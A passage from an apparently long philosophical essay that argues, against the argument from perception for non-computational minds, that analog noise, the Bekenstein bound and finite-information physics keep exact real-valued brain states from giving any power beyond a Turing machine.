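So continuity in the nervous system doesn't have to produce any behaviour that a digital machine can't imitate. But this result covers only typed answers. When the analyser types 3.14, its moving parts are in some exact position, and the computer contains nothing in that position. If we cared about the moving parts, the imitation would be no use to us. Step 2 is about Maria's state when she looks at the line, not about what she says. Turing knew that his game set such matters aside. He did not deny that there is a mystery about consciousness, but he thought nobody had to solve it to find out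 how well a machine could play.

### Quantities that an observer can use

In *Real Numbers and Hypercomputation*, Piccinini restricted what counts as computing so that moving objects would not refute the physical Church–Turing thesis. A quantity is relevant to a computation only if an ordinary human observer can use it. In reply to readers, he explained that he meant using it to learn the values of an independently specified function, such as addition. This requires observing the quantity, and two observations count as different only if the observer can tell them apart.

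For example, we can add 3.1 and 4.2 by laying a 3.1-centimetre rod end to end with a 4.2-centimetre rod and measuring the result. The rods presumably have uncomputable exact lengths, and so does the pair. But we learn only that the sum is about 7.3, which any computer could calculate.

Corey Maley objected that a value can be usable without being observable. A voltage in a wire or a nerve fibre can have an exact real value and act on other parts of the system, so the system uses the value although nobody observes it. He also worried that the condition might rule out hypercomputation by definition, because if the only inputs that count are ones an observer can write down, there can be no uncomputable inputs.

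The second worry is overstated. Piccinini's condition rules out schemes that need an infinitely precise input or output, but the box with the keypad and the lamp would satisfy it, since anyone could type in the numbers and see the colours. His definition leaves open whether such a box can exist.

Maley's first point matters more for minds. No human observer reads the voltages in Maria's head. Her nerve cells respond to them, so the question is whether a later process can distinguish two values. Piccinini allowed that one could extend the notion of an observer to neural networks, as long as they can discriminate between their observations. Another reader pointed out that all physical systems are noisy, so a discrete set of states can describe them, but that such a description still approximates something continuous. An exact voltage can therefore have effects that no later process can reliably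 distinguish from those of a slightly different voltage.

Another reason a computationalist can't rely on Piccinini's condition alone is that it specifies which quantities belong to a computation, not which belong to a mind. If the exact voltage mattered to Maria's experience but not to any computation in her brain, her mind would include something besides computation, and the argument from perception would have succeeded.

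### Does the reply refute step 2?

The reasoning about limited spaces restricts how many of Maria's states anything could reliably tell apart, not how many she has. Similarly, there are uncountably many numbers between 0 and 1 even if an observer can distinguish only a thousand of them. Refuting step 2 requires the further premise that differences no process in the mind can reliably detect are not differences between mental states.

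Matching isn't transitive, so that premise can't be stated in the obvious way, as the claim that two states are the same whenever nothing can tell them apart. A better version follows Turing's treatment of π. Maria has a finite list of possible states, and looking at a line puts her into one of them at random, with probabilities that depend on the line's length. She would then have a smooth curve of correct answers and non-transitive matches, like the device that rounds to the nearest centimetre.

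A defender could reply that the probabilities are exact real numbers, different for every length, so there is a continuum. But that would be a continuum of probabilities, not of mental states. A loaded die can have any of uncountably many biases, but it still lands on one of six faces. This also answers Maley's point as it applies to Maria, since the exact length can affect her by changing the probabilities even if there isn't a separate mental state for each length.

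The defender can reject the finite list without contradiction and insist that Maria has uncountably many states, most of which nothing will ever distinguish. But step 2 is a premise and needs support. Her reports, her choices between lines, her memories and recordings from her brain all have finite resolution, so whatever they turn out to be, a long enough finite list of states would fit them equally well. The reply therefore removes the evidence that perception seemed to provide for step 2, without proving step 2 false. That is enough to stop the argument, because a computationalist only has to show that nobody has established its premises. The defender is left with theoretical considerations, such as Pruss's worry about arbitrary boundaries.

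The most doubtful assumption in the reply is that a difference too small to matter now will never matter later. Turing's avalanche example gives reason to question it. A process that doubled every difference would need only 22 doublings to turn the extra nanometre in Maria's line into 4 millimetres, which she could see. But it would also double the errors. If noise in her eyes had introduced an error of one millimetre at the start, that error would have grown to 4 kilometres by then.

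## What uncomputable inputs and infinitely precise states can compute

If Maria has a separate mental state for every exact length, the most direct argument against computationalism would show that these states let her do something no Turing machine can do, like the box whose lamp shows whether a program will ever stop. Mathematicians know a good deal about when exact real values give a system that kind of power.

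### Algorithms with endless inputs

A Turing machine can't read all the digits of a real number, but it can work with approximations as precise as it needs. In the standard definition, which *Complexity Theory meets Ordinary Differential Equations* (2026) sets out, a source of information called an oracle supplies these approximations. For any whole number *m*, it gives a fraction within 2⁻ᵐ of the input *x*. A function is computable if a single machine can produce its value to any requested precision for every input.

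The input doesn't have to be computable. A program can square *h*, the number whose digits encode the answers to the halting problem, as well as double it. To get *h*² to within a thousandth, the program requests *h* to within one three-thousandth and squares the approximation it receives. *Computability Models* (2022) points out that the definition separates computing *x* from computing a function of *x* once *x* is available.

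The oracle supplies approximations instead of digits because a machine that works digit by digit can't always do even simple arithmetic. According to *An analytic system with a computable hyperbolic sink whose basin of attraction* (2014), Turing noticed that multiplying by 3 would fail. Suppose the input so far is 0.3333. The machine has to start by printing either 0 or 1 before the decimal point. If the next digit is a 2, the answer is below 1, and if it is a 4, the answer is above 1, so the machine can't safely print either while the 3s continue. A machine that works with approximations can triple 0.3333 and print 0.9999, which is close enough whichever digit comes next.

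If Maria could read as many digits as she liked off a line exactly 10 + *h* centimetres long, she could solve the halting problem. But a Turing machine with the same line as its oracle could do the same, so her success would be no evidence that her mind did anything except follow an algorithm.

### Why no algorithm can recognise exactly one half

Some simple questions about real numbers are beyond any algorithm. One of them is whether a length is exactly half a metre.

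Suppose a program could always answer this question correctly. When the length is exactly 0.5, the oracle can reply "0.5" to every request, and the program must eventually stop making requests and print "yes". Suppose its most precise request was for the length to within a billionth of a metre. If the length were instead 0.5 plus half a billionth, "0.5" would still be a correct reply to every request the program made, so it would print "yes" again, which would be wrong.

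The same reasoning shows that every computable function of real numbers is continuous, so a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output. As *On the Complexity of Real Functions* explains, a machine reads its input only to some finite precision and would do the same for any other input that matches it to that precision. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at some point is therefore uncomputable there.

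The difficulty arises only when the two numbers are equal. *Real Hypercomputation and Continuity* notes that a machine can always confirm that two unequal numbers are unequal. If the length is 0.5000001, the machine can tell that it isn't 0.5 by requesting its value to within a hundred-millionth. But if the length is exactly 0.5, the machine will keep making finer requests forever.

The halting problem has the same asymmetry, since running a program can confirm that it stops but not that it never stops. Anyone who could test for exact equality could solve the halting problem. For any program, we can define a number that equals 1/2 if the program never stops and 1/2 + 2⁻ⁿ if it stops at step *n*. Running the program for *m* steps gives this number to within 2⁻ᵐ, but testing whether it is exactly 1/2 would reveal whether the program ever stops.

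So if Maria could always recognise a length of exactly half a metre, with no margin of error, she could do something no algorithm can. Step 2 doesn't give her that ability. The mercury in a thermometer has a different height for every temperature, but nothing in the thermometer signals when the temperature is exactly 20 degrees.

One might object that a definition of computability is too strict if it excludes such simple jumps. *On the Complexity of Real Functions* mentions that step functions are the best description of some natural phenomena, such as quantum energy levels. A real thermostat set to turn the heating off at 20 degrees only approximates a jump, because it switches at slightly different temperatures on different occasions. It gets the answer right except when the temperature is very close to 20 degrees, and an algorithm can do that too.

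### What tossing a coin adds

Tossing a fair coin forever, like recording radioactive decays, yields an uncomputable sequence with probability one, but this alone isn't hypercomputation. A more serious candidate would be a computer that used random tosses to compute a definite function that no ordinary program can compute.

De Leeuw, Moore and colleagues (1956) ruled this out in *Computability by Probabilistic Machines*. As Rumyantsev and Shen (2013) state the theorem in *Probabilistic Constructions of Computable Objects*, if a coin-tossing machine prints a particular infinite sequence with probability above zero, that sequence is computable.

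The reason is that an ordinary program can simulate the tosses. Suppose a machine prints a sequence *s* with a probability of 10%. The probability that its output agrees with *s* up to the *n*th digit falls towards 10% as *n* grows, so after a certain number of digits, say 50, it is below 11%. An ordinary program can have those 50 digits built in. To find the 51st digit, it works through all the possible results of one toss, then of two tosses, then of three, and so on. It keeps one running total for the probability of the runs that print the 50 digits followed by 0, and another for those that print them followed by 1. The correct continuation has a probability of at least 10%, which leaves less than 1% for the wrong one. The program waits until one of the totals passes 5% and prints that digit. It finds each later digit in the same way, so it prints all of *s* without tossing a coin.

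*Probabilistic Computability and Choice* (2013) describes this result as an early predecessor of a theorem that Gerald Sacks proved in 1963. Sacks showed that if a Turing machine with an endless random sequence as its oracle has any chance above zero of computing a particular number, that number is computable without the oracle. *Infinite computations with random oracles* (2013) concludes that random choices do not enlarge the set of computable functions.

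So if the exact length of Maria's line is a matter of chance, it is almost certainly uncomputable, but the probability that any program could extract the answers to the halting problem from its digits is zero. The same is true of any other uncomputable function chosen in advance.

Randomness does help when many different answers would do. No program can print an uncomputable sequence, but endless coin tosses produce one with probability one. *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010) gives a less trivial example. For some infinite sets of whole numbers, no program can list an infinite subset, but a coin-tossing machine can do so with any probability below one.

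The 1956 theorem also assumes that the coin is fair, or at least that a program can compute its bias. In *Super-Turing Computation*, Hava Siegelmann describes a network of simple units attached to a coin that lands heads with a fixed probability *p*, which can be any real number. The units receive only heads or tails, never *p* itself, but the network can work out the digits of *p* from the proportion of heads over many tosses. If *p* is uncomputable, the network can therefore do things that no Turing machine can.

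Each further binary digit requires about four times as many tosses, so the fortieth takes about a trillion trillion, or nearly 40 million years at a billion tosses a second. The result still matters for the version of the finite-resolution reply in which Maria has finitely many possible states and the exact length of a line affects only their probabilities. Exact probabilities could in principle support an uncomputable process, although someone would first have to encode the answers in them.

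### Neural networks with real-valued weights

The best-known case in which precision adds computational power comes from *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994), which describes networks with a fixed, finite number of units connected in loops. Each unit holds a value between 0 and 1. At each step, it adds up the values of the other units and the current input, each multiplied by a number called a weight, and adds a constant. If the result is below 0, the unit's new value is 0. If it is above 1, the new value is 1. Otherwise, the new value is the result itself.

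The network reads a string of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time, and eventually answers yes or no. Computer scientists call a set of such strings a language, and a machine recognises the language if it answers yes to every string in it and no to all others. Any yes-or-no question about whole numbers or texts can take this form, including whether a given program stops. Which languages a network can recognise depends on what sort of numbers its weights are.

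| Weights | What the network can recognise |
| --- | --- |
| Whole numbers | Whatever a finite automaton can |
| Fractions | Whatever a Turing machine can |
| Real numbers | Every language, including the uncomputable ones |

A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many internal states and no tape. With whole-number weights, every unit's value is 0 or 1. A network of 20 units therefore has at most 2²⁰ states, about a million, and is a finite automaton.

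With fractional weights, a single unit can store a string of any length. Cabessa and Strozecki (2023), in *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe a way to do this with base-4 numbers, in which the digit 3 stands for a 1 in the string and the digit 1 stands for a 0. The string 1110 becomes 0.3331 in base 4, which is 3/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 + 1/256. Dividing the value by 4 makes room for a new first digit, and multiplying it by 4 moves the first digit in front of the point. Two such units can store the parts of a Turing machine's tape to the left and right of its head.

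Real-valued weights allow the designer to build an endless string into the network from the start. List all the strings of 0s and 1s in order of length, and suppose that the right answers to some question about the first four are yes, no, yes, yes. Writing 3 for yes and 1 for no gives 0.3133 in base 4, or 0.87109375 in ordinary decimals. The network gets the answers back by repeatedly multiplying by 4:

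| Stored value | Multiplied by 4 | Whole-number part | Answer | Remainder to store |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.87109375 | 3.484375 | 3 | yes | 0.484375 |
| 0.484375 | 1.9375 | 1 | no | 0.9375 |
| 0.9375 | 3.75 | 3 | yes | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 3 | yes | 0 |

If the digits go on forever, the weight can contain the answer for every string. To decide a string, the network counts to its place in the list and reads the digit there. This works for any language, because the digits can form any sequence, including one that no program can produce. For the halting problem, the weight would contain the same information as *h*.

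With only 1s and 3s as digits, a number that starts with 1 lies between 1/3 and 1/2, and a number that starts with 3 lies between 5/6 and 1. The network therefore only has to distinguish numbers at least 1/3 apart. It doesn't need to test real numbers for exact equality, which no algorithm can do.

Reading the list this way takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the string. There are about two million strings with up to 20 symbols, and each further symbol doubles the number. Siegelmann and Sontag also showed that the networks can recognise the class of languages called P/poly in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. This class contains every language that a Turing machine can recognise in polynomial time with the help of an extra string called advice. The advice need not be computable. It can depend on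 the input's length but not on which symbols the input contains, and its own length must also stay within a fixed power of the input's length.

P/poly leaves out most languages but includes some uncomputable ones. One example is the language that contains the string of *n* 1s exactly when the *n*th program stops on its own text. It has at most one string of each length, so one symbol of advice per length is enough to decide it.

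In their proof, Siegelmann and Sontag stored circuits in the weight, which is more efficient than storing single answers. The weight contains, in base 9, the wiring diagrams of an infinite series of circuits, one for each input length. The network reads out the diagram for the length of its input and simulates that circuit. Fewer than a thousand units are enough, and only one weight has to be irrational. They also showed that more complicated units, such as ones that multiply their inputs together, give at most a polynomial speedup.

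### Where the answers come from

The network with *h* in its weight looks up whether a program stops rather than working it out. Whoever set the weight would have had to know the answers already or find the right number by luck. The logician Martin Davis made this objection in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, and added that no finite amount of data could distinguish a computable sequence from an uncomputable one. So even someone who owned such a network could never confirm that it computed something uncomputable.

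Davis's *Precision and Turing-computability* (2002), a message to a mailing list, replies to José Félix Costa's defense of the work. Costa had argued that the networks' inputs are finite strings, so they introduce nothing uncomputable, and that the theorem about P/poly doesn't imply that anyone could build the networks. Both points are right, but Davis was objecting to the subtitle of Siegelmann's book, *Beyond the Turing Limit*, and an uncomputable weight gives a network uncomputable information just as an uncomputable input would.

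Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann (1997) showed in *Computational Power of Neural Networks* that the more information a network's weights contain, the more the network can do in polynomial time. They measured the information in a weight by the length of the shortest program that can produce its digits, and found infinitely many levels of computational power between networks with rational weights and networks with arbitrary real ones. Cabessa and Strozecki extended this result to networks whose weights change over time and to networks with random elements.

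The answers to the halting problem contain little information. The first million can be worked out from the number of those programs that stop, which takes only 20 bits to write down. A computer could run all million programs side by side until that many had stopped, and then conclude that the rest never would. A random weight contains far more information, because no program much shorter than its digits can produce them. Yet by Sacks's theorem, a network with a random weight has probability zero of solving the halting problem. A weight can therefore be uncomputable and full of information without helping to answer an uncomputable question chosen in advance.

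The exact value of a weight also makes no difference to any finite stretch of behaviour, only to what the network would do if it ran forever. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that the number of digits that can affect a run is at most proportional to the number of steps. If a network takes a thousand steps a second for a hundred years and reads one digit at every step, it will read about three trillion digits, which would fit on an ordinary hard disk. A Turing machine with those digits in its program would behave identically for the whole century.

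A defender of the argument from perception could reply that abilities concern what a thing would do, not just what it actually does. That is fair, since a Turing machine's unlimited tape is also an idealisation. But it means that nothing Maria has ever done could be evidence that she was using exact values.

Siegelmann and Sontag said their work might have nothing to do with thought, because scientists often regard neurons as low-precision devices. They also suggested that limits on precision might apply only to observers and to a system's contact with its surroundings. Their networks receive and produce only 0s and 1s, which would satisfy Piccinini's requirement that an observer be able to use a computation's inputs and outputs. In *Neural and Super-Turing Computing* (2003), Siegelmann argued that a natural model of neural computing leads to hypercomputation. Whether brains could work like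 the model depends on whether its results still hold when there is noise.

### An error that grows fourfold at each step

Siegelmann and Sontag call their networks mildly robust. For a run of any given length, sufficiently small errors don't change the result. But the longer the run, the smaller the errors have to be, and the noise in a real device doesn't shrink as the calculation gets longer.

In the base-4 readout, this quickly becomes a problem, because each step multiplies both the stored value and any error in it by 4. An error of one millionth grows to about a thousandth after five steps and to about 1.05 after ten. That is more than the whole range of values a unit can have, so the answers from then on have nothing to do with the original weight. Reading a hundred answers would require an initial error of less than one part in 10⁶⁰. If the noise were about 1% of the range, as it is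 in the cones of the eye, the readout would be unreliable by the fourth answer.

Setting the weight perfectly would not help if the units were noisy, because an error introduced at any step grows in the same way.

### How noise reduces analog systems to finite automata

A different design might conceivably avoid this amplification. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that no design does, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (1996), and a journal version (1998). Their theorem applies to any system that meets four conditions:

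- Its state consists of finitely many quantities, each with a limited range.
- It works in separate time steps.
- Noise disturbs the state at every step, with probabilities that vary smoothly from one value to the next, except perhaps at the borders between a few regions.
- The probability that its answer is right exceeds one half by a fixed margin, however long the input is.

Such a system can recognise only languages that a finite automaton can recognise. This holds however small the noise is, however long the system runs, and even if its weights are exact, uncomputable real numbers. It also holds if the system uses discontinuous operations, which Siegelmann and Sontag did not allow.

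The proof resembles Turing's argument about patches of ink. Because of the noise, each input leaves the system with a probability distribution over its possible states. Suppose the system has to treat two inputs differently, meaning that some further string of symbols calls for a yes after one and a no after the other. Later processing cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart, so these two must already differ by some minimum amount. Since the noise smooths every distribution and the range of states is limited, only finitely many distributions can all differ from one another by that much. A finite automaton with one state for each of them can therefore give the same answers.

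The minimum difference is essential to this reasoning. Maass and Orponen found that Mike Casey's earlier proof of a similar result was wrong because it assumed that a limited space has room for only finitely many separate regions. Infinitely many separate intervals can fit between 0 and 1 if they keep getting shorter, as do the intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on.

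A finite automaton can't check whether a string of arbitrary length contains equally many 0s and 1s, because that requires counting without limit. But a laptop is strictly a finite automaton too, since its memory is finite, and so was the Manchester computer, with its 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ states. The theorem therefore implies only that noisy brains lack the extra power that exact values seemed to provide, not that they are weaker than ordinary computers.

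Maass and Orponen also proved a converse. For every language that a finite automaton can recognise, some network recognises it without error, provided that the noise can't move any value by more than some small distance.

Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise has no such limit, since very large disturbances are rare but always possible. *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* (Maass and Sontag, 1999) proved that a network with this kind of noise can't even recognise the strings that begin with 0, which only requires storing one symbol until the string ends.

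With this kind of noise, there is a fixed probability *c* at every step that the next state is independent of the present one, as if the network had been reset at random. After *r* steps, the probability that any trace of the first symbol survives is at most (1 − *c*)ʳ. Suppose *c* is one in a thousand and the network has to be right 90% of the time. It must output yes at least 90% of the time if the first symbol was 0 and at most 10% of the time if it was 1. That difference of at least 80 percentage points is possible only while (1 − *c*)ʳ is at least 0.8, which is no longer true after 224 steps. For any smaller *c* above zero, the network still fails, but after more steps.

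A noisy network can still recognise the strings that end with 0, because it answers just after reading the last symbol. Maass and Sontag showed that, for all but finitely many strings, its answer depends only on a fixed number of symbols at the end.

The theorem is compatible with people remembering how a sentence began, because it concerns strings of unlimited length. If *c* is one in a trillion trillion, the network will keep its first symbol for longer than anybody needs. Laptops are similarly useful even though rare large disturbances can flip the bits in their memory.

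### Systems outside the noise theorems

The theorems don't refute step 2, because noise doesn't reduce the number of possible states. But given the theorems, a defender who accepts the noise can't argue that Maria's exact states give her mind abilities that a Turing machine lacks.

The third condition, smoothness, excludes some strange kinds of noise. If the noise could only add or subtract whole thousandths, it would never change the fourth decimal place or any later one, and a system could keep its answers there. Maass and Orponen could call the condition mild because almost all values would have to be impossible for noise of this sort.

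The restriction to separate time steps matters less for brains than one might expect, because Maass and Orponen also covered networks of spiking neurons. They divided time into windows of, for instance, 30 milliseconds and treated the exact moment of each spike within a window as one of the system's continuous quantities. Spike timing had seemed to let a neuron transmit an exact real number, but noise in the timing prevents this. Their theorem does not cover a process that changes without any steps.

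The condition about limited range is the most important one, because a Turing machine's unlimited tape violates it. *Noisy Turing Machines* reviews research on such machines under infinitesimal noise. One study found that deciding whether a machine accepts its input under noise of every size, however small, is exactly as hard as deciding whether a program runs forever. Infinitesimal noise therefore doesn't reduce machines with unlimited memory to finite automata. This doesn't make hypercomputation possible, though, because no single run of a machine involves noise of every size.

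Unlimited memory also makes it possible to overcome noise by averaging. If Maria had an endless supply of paper and looked at a line that never changed, she could compare it with a standard again and again and write down each result. As with the biased coin, she could eventually work out as many digits of the length as she wanted from this record, provided that she knew the exact pattern of her own errors. If those digits encoded the answers to the halting problem, she could read them off. But each further decimal digit would take about a hundred times as many comparisons, and detecting a difference of even a nanometre would take her millions of years. A robot with a Turing machine for a brain, the same noisy eyes and the same supply of paper could produce the same record.

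## Whether the physical world contains exact real-valued states

The argument from perception starts with the physical claim that Maria's pencil line could have any length between 10 and 11 centimetres, with no smallest difference between possible lengths. Unless her mind is separate from her brain, something in the brain must also vary that finely. Noise would stop her from using exact values, but those values could still exist.

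### Real numbers in physical theories

Physical theories nearly always use real numbers for lengths, times and voltages. Real numbers are good tools for calculation, but their use in these theories is weak evidence that a length has infinitely many meaningful digits. For example, engineers calculate how water flows with equations that treat it as perfectly continuous, and the equations work very well although water consists of molecules.

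Measurements can't provide evidence that physical quantities have exact real values. As Szudzik (2012) points out in *Is Turing's Thesis the Consequence of a More General Physical Principle?*, a distance measured with a metre stick is a whole number of the stick's smallest divisions, and better instruments only have finer divisions. The best atomic clocks are accurate to about one part in 10¹⁸, and a theory in which every quantity changed in steps a trillion times smaller than that would fit the same data.

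The pencil line is a poor candidate for an exact length anyway. It consists of flakes of graphite, whose atoms are about 0.15 nanometres apart and constantly vibrating. Its length in metres means little beyond the tenth decimal place, because nothing determines which atom is the last one or where that atom ends. A defender of step 1 could choose another quantity, such as the distance between the centres of two atoms. But on most interpretations of quantum mechanics, particles don't have exact positions either. (Bohmian mechanics, which adds exact positions to the theory, is the best-known exception.)

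### The Bekenstein bound

In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on how much information a region of space can hold. If an object with total energy *E* fits inside a sphere of radius *R*, its entropy *S* obeys

S ≤ 2πER / ħc

Here *c* is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. When an object's possible states are all equally likely, its entropy is the natural logarithm of the number of states. Dividing by ln 2 converts the entropy to bits.

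Bekenstein explains in *How does the entropy/information bound work?* that the bound came from thought experiments about black holes. An object that falls into a black hole takes its entropy with it, but the black hole gains energy, so its entropy rises. If the object had very little energy and a lot of entropy, total entropy would fall, violating the generalised second law of thermodynamics.

A human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms and has about the same volume as a sphere with a radius of 6.7 centimetres. Nearly all its energy is its mass times *c*², so the bound becomes

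S ≤ 2πmcR / ħ = 2π × 1.5 × (3.00 × 10⁸) × 0.067 / (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁴²

Dividing by ln 2 gives 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. This upper limit is very loose, since 1.5 kilograms of water at body temperature has an entropy of a little under 10²⁷ bits.

The bound applies to complete, isolated objects whose own gravity is weak. A living brain isn't isolated, because blood and heat flow through it, but we can apply the bound to a larger sphere that contains it. For a sealed room with a mass of 5 tonnes and a radius of 3 metres, with Maria and her pencil line inside, the limit is about 4 × 10⁴⁷ bits.

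"Complete" means that *E* has to include everything the object needs in order to have the states in question. The physicist Don Page imagined a sphere divided into many thin shells by perfectly conducting walls. A single particle of light could be in any of the shells, so extra walls add possible states without adding to the energy of the light. Bekenstein replied that the walls need charged particles to keep the light in, and that the mass of these particles raises *E* by more than enough to satisfy the bound.

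Physicists still disagree about how to state the bound. According to *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018), it fails under one natural definition of energy and entropy. *Bound states and the Bekenstein bound* discusses another problem, that some systems would violate the bound if nature had tens of millions of kinds of light particle, though there is no evidence of so many. Casini (2008), in *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, found a version that avoids this problem and holds automatically in quantum field theory. It compares the state of a region with the state of empty space. *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023) interprets Casini's version as a statement about how well a test can distinguish the two states.

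### Continuous amplitudes and finite information

According to quantum mechanics, a single electron has far more possible states than any measurement can distinguish. Measuring an electron's spin along a vertical axis always gives up or down. Before the measurement, the spin has amplitude *a* for up and *b* for down, where |a|² is the probability of up and |a|² + |b|² = 1. Amplitudes vary continuously, so the electron has uncountably many possible spin states. In some of them, the probability of up is exactly *h*, the number whose digits encode the answers to the halting problem.

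Measuring such an electron reveals almost nothing about *h*. The result is up or down, and the measurement leaves the spin in the matching state, so the original amplitudes are lost. Nobody can copy the electron's state first, because quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown state. Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that *n* of these two-state systems, on their own, can't convey more than *n* bits.

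Two spin states with very similar amplitudes are hard to tell apart, just as two lines whose lengths differ by a nanometre are. If the angle between the states is a billionth of a radian, the best possible measurement identifies the right one 50.00000005% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The Bekenstein bound allows a brain to have a continuum of states, provided that nothing can reliably tell more than a finite number of them apart. Muraleedharan cited the bound to deny that a physical system can store real numbers. This denial is correct if storing a number means being able to retrieve it, but it doesn't contradict Csanád's conclusion that some part of the brain has a continuum of possible states.

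The computer scientist Edward Ashford Lee made a related objection in "Are Real Numbers Real?", part of *Plato and the Nerd* (2017). He argued that people who infer from the bound that nature is digital confuse the entropy of discrete quantities with that of continuous ones. Only the first measures information in bits.

The bound supports one of the assumptions that Gödel thought would make Turing's argument valid, namely that the observable consequences of physical laws have only finite precision. It doesn't show that unobservable differences are unreal.

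### Gisin's case against real numbers in physics

The physicist Nicolas Gisin thinks exact real-valued states are unreal. In *Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics* (2018), he argued that every bit of information has to occupy some space, so a finite volume can contain only finitely many bits. But a typical real number contains infinitely many. A single real number could encode the answers to every yes-or-no question in any language. Gisin concluded that the position of a marble's centre can't be a real number. In his view, the first digits of its position have definite values, while the distant digits have none yet and acquire them at random over time.

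Gisin and Flavio Del Santo turned this into a definition of "finite-information quantities". Each binary digit of such a quantity has a propensity *q*, which is its tendency to become 1. A digit is settled if *q* is 0 or 1 and completely open if *q* is 1/2. As *Naturalistic intuitionism for physics* (2025) explains, the information in a digit is 1 − H(q), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q), and the total over all the digits has to be finite. Here is an example:

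| Digit | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All later digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Propensity to be 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Information in bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0 |

This quantity starts with 0.101, its next digit will probably be 1, and it contains about 3.56 bits of information. Del Santo and Gisin require propensities to be rational numbers, which keeps them from reintroducing infinite information.

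Callegaro, Pennecchi and Bich objected that if the scheme's digits are independent in one unit, they can become dependent in another. Suppose a length is between 0 and 1 yard and all its binary digits are undetermined. In feet, the number is three times as large, so the two binary digits before the point can be 00, 01 or 10, but never 11. The digits now depend on one another, although the length hasn't changed. Del Santo and Gisin (2020), in *Reply to a "Comment on 'Physics without determinism'"*, accepted this as a criticism of their example but not of the general idea. They suggested setting each digit by a majority vote among several recent random bits, so that neighbouring digits are related from the start.

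In *From Quantum Cryptography to Intuitionism and beyond*, Gisin (2026) now describes finite-information quantities as "not real mathematics". He prefers intuitionism, a form of mathematics in which new information about a number can come into existence over time. He also speculates that nature can create only a limited number of new bits per second in each cubic metre, though he admits the idea is still very vague.

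Kwok (2020), in *Should Classical Physics Be Interpreted Indeterministically?*, objects that Gisin confuses a length with the number that represents it. A pencil's length is one number in centimetres and another in inches, so neither number is part of the pencil, and the infinite information may belong only to the numbers. This is a fair point about digits, but the problem remains, because the ratio between the lengths of two pencils is the same in all units, and if both lengths are exact, so is the ratio. Kwok leaves open how much information a length itself contains.

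Gisin also argues by analogy. Most physicists reject the exact particle positions of Bohmian mechanics as unnecessary additions to quantum theory, so he asks why they accept the unobservable digits of classical physics. Fraser and Miller (2025), in *From Classical to Quantum Indeterminacy, and Back*, reply that the cases differ because we can give every classical quantity an exact value without changing any prediction. The Kochen–Specker theorem shows that we can't do this for all quantum quantities at once, unless the value that a measurement reveals depends on what else we choose to measure.

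Fraser and Miller are right that the analogy is imperfect, but this doesn't prove that the digits exist. Gisin's version of classical mechanics makes the same predictions as the standard one, so no classical experiment could decide between them. He concedes in *Time Really Passes, Science Can't Deny That* (2016) that classical and quantum theory as they stand allow infinitely many bits in a finite volume. His main argument, that every bit needs space, is convincing for readable bits but weaker for digits that nobody could ever read. If he is right, Maria's line has no exact length and step 1 is false.

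### Can a finite effect depend on infinitely much information?

In *Information Processing Finitism* (2025), Pruss proposes a principle about causes that is compatible with exact quantities. It says that nothing with finite informational content can essentially depend on anything with infinite informational content. The word "essentially" allows an effect to depend on a finite part of something infinite. Pruss doesn't claim that the principle is true, only that someone should develop it.

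Standard physics seems to violate causal finitism, the view that nothing can have infinitely many causes, because today's exact temperature in Waco, Texas, depends on exact temperatures and pressures elsewhere yesterday. To avoid this, we could suppose that an exact quantity consists of an endless list of discrete entries, like digits, and that each later entry depends on only finitely many earlier ones. Ordinary digits won't work because, as Turing noticed, even the first digit of a number multiplied by 3 can depend on infinitely many digits of the original. Pruss instead uses a list of approximations, of which the *k*th may be wrong by as much as 1/*k*. This works for every continuous function from the numbers between 0 and 1 to themselves. But many different lists then stand for the same number, so nature would contain differences that don't affect any physical quantity.

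A code with exactly one list for each number would avoid this, but Pruss proved that no such code works for every continuous function. Suppose one entry records whether a number is at least 1/2. For any threshold *t* between 0 and 1, there is a continuous function whose value is at least 1/2 exactly when its input is at least *t*. So for each of these uncountably many thresholds, finitely many entries of the input would have to determine whether the input is at least *t*. But finite sets of entries can determine the answers to only countably many different questions. Pruss showed that the same problem arises whatever the entry records.

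The actual laws of nature might need only a few functions, but Pruss (2025) proved in *On finitistic addition* that addition alone causes the problem if numbers are coded in symbols from a finite alphabet. Suppose the first symbol of *x* + *y* depends on only the first ten symbols of *x* and the first ten of *y*. There are finitely many strings of ten symbols, so as *y* runs through the real numbers, there are only finitely many different sets of *x* values that make the sum begin with, say, a 7. But changing *y* shifts that set along the number line, and every set except the empty one and the whole line has infinitely many different shifted copies. The first symbol would therefore have to be the same for every number, and so would each of the others, which makes the code useless. Someone who wants both exact quantities and finite causes has to accept differences that have no effect.

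Pruss also pointed out that perception seems to require infinite precision at boundaries. A brain can presumably distinguish only finitely many positions of a voltmeter's needle, and if the exact position determines which one it registers, some positions must lie right on the edge between two. In one of his examples, a device shows 12.3 whenever its input is between 12.23 and 12.34, inclusive. If the input is exactly 12.34, it seems that no finite number of its digits could rule out a slightly larger value. Even a mind with two possible states could then depend on infinitely many digits. Pruss adds that the problem disappears if the boundary happens to line up with the digits. Suppose someone feels pain exactly when a voltage in the brain is at least 0.50 millivolts. If nature recorded voltages as decimal digits in millivolts, which Pruss thinks it obviously doesn't, two digits after the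 point would be enough. Even if the boundary doesn't line up, a value exactly on it has probability zero if the quantity varies continuously, and finitely many digits are enough for any other value.

### A computable wave that becomes uncomputable

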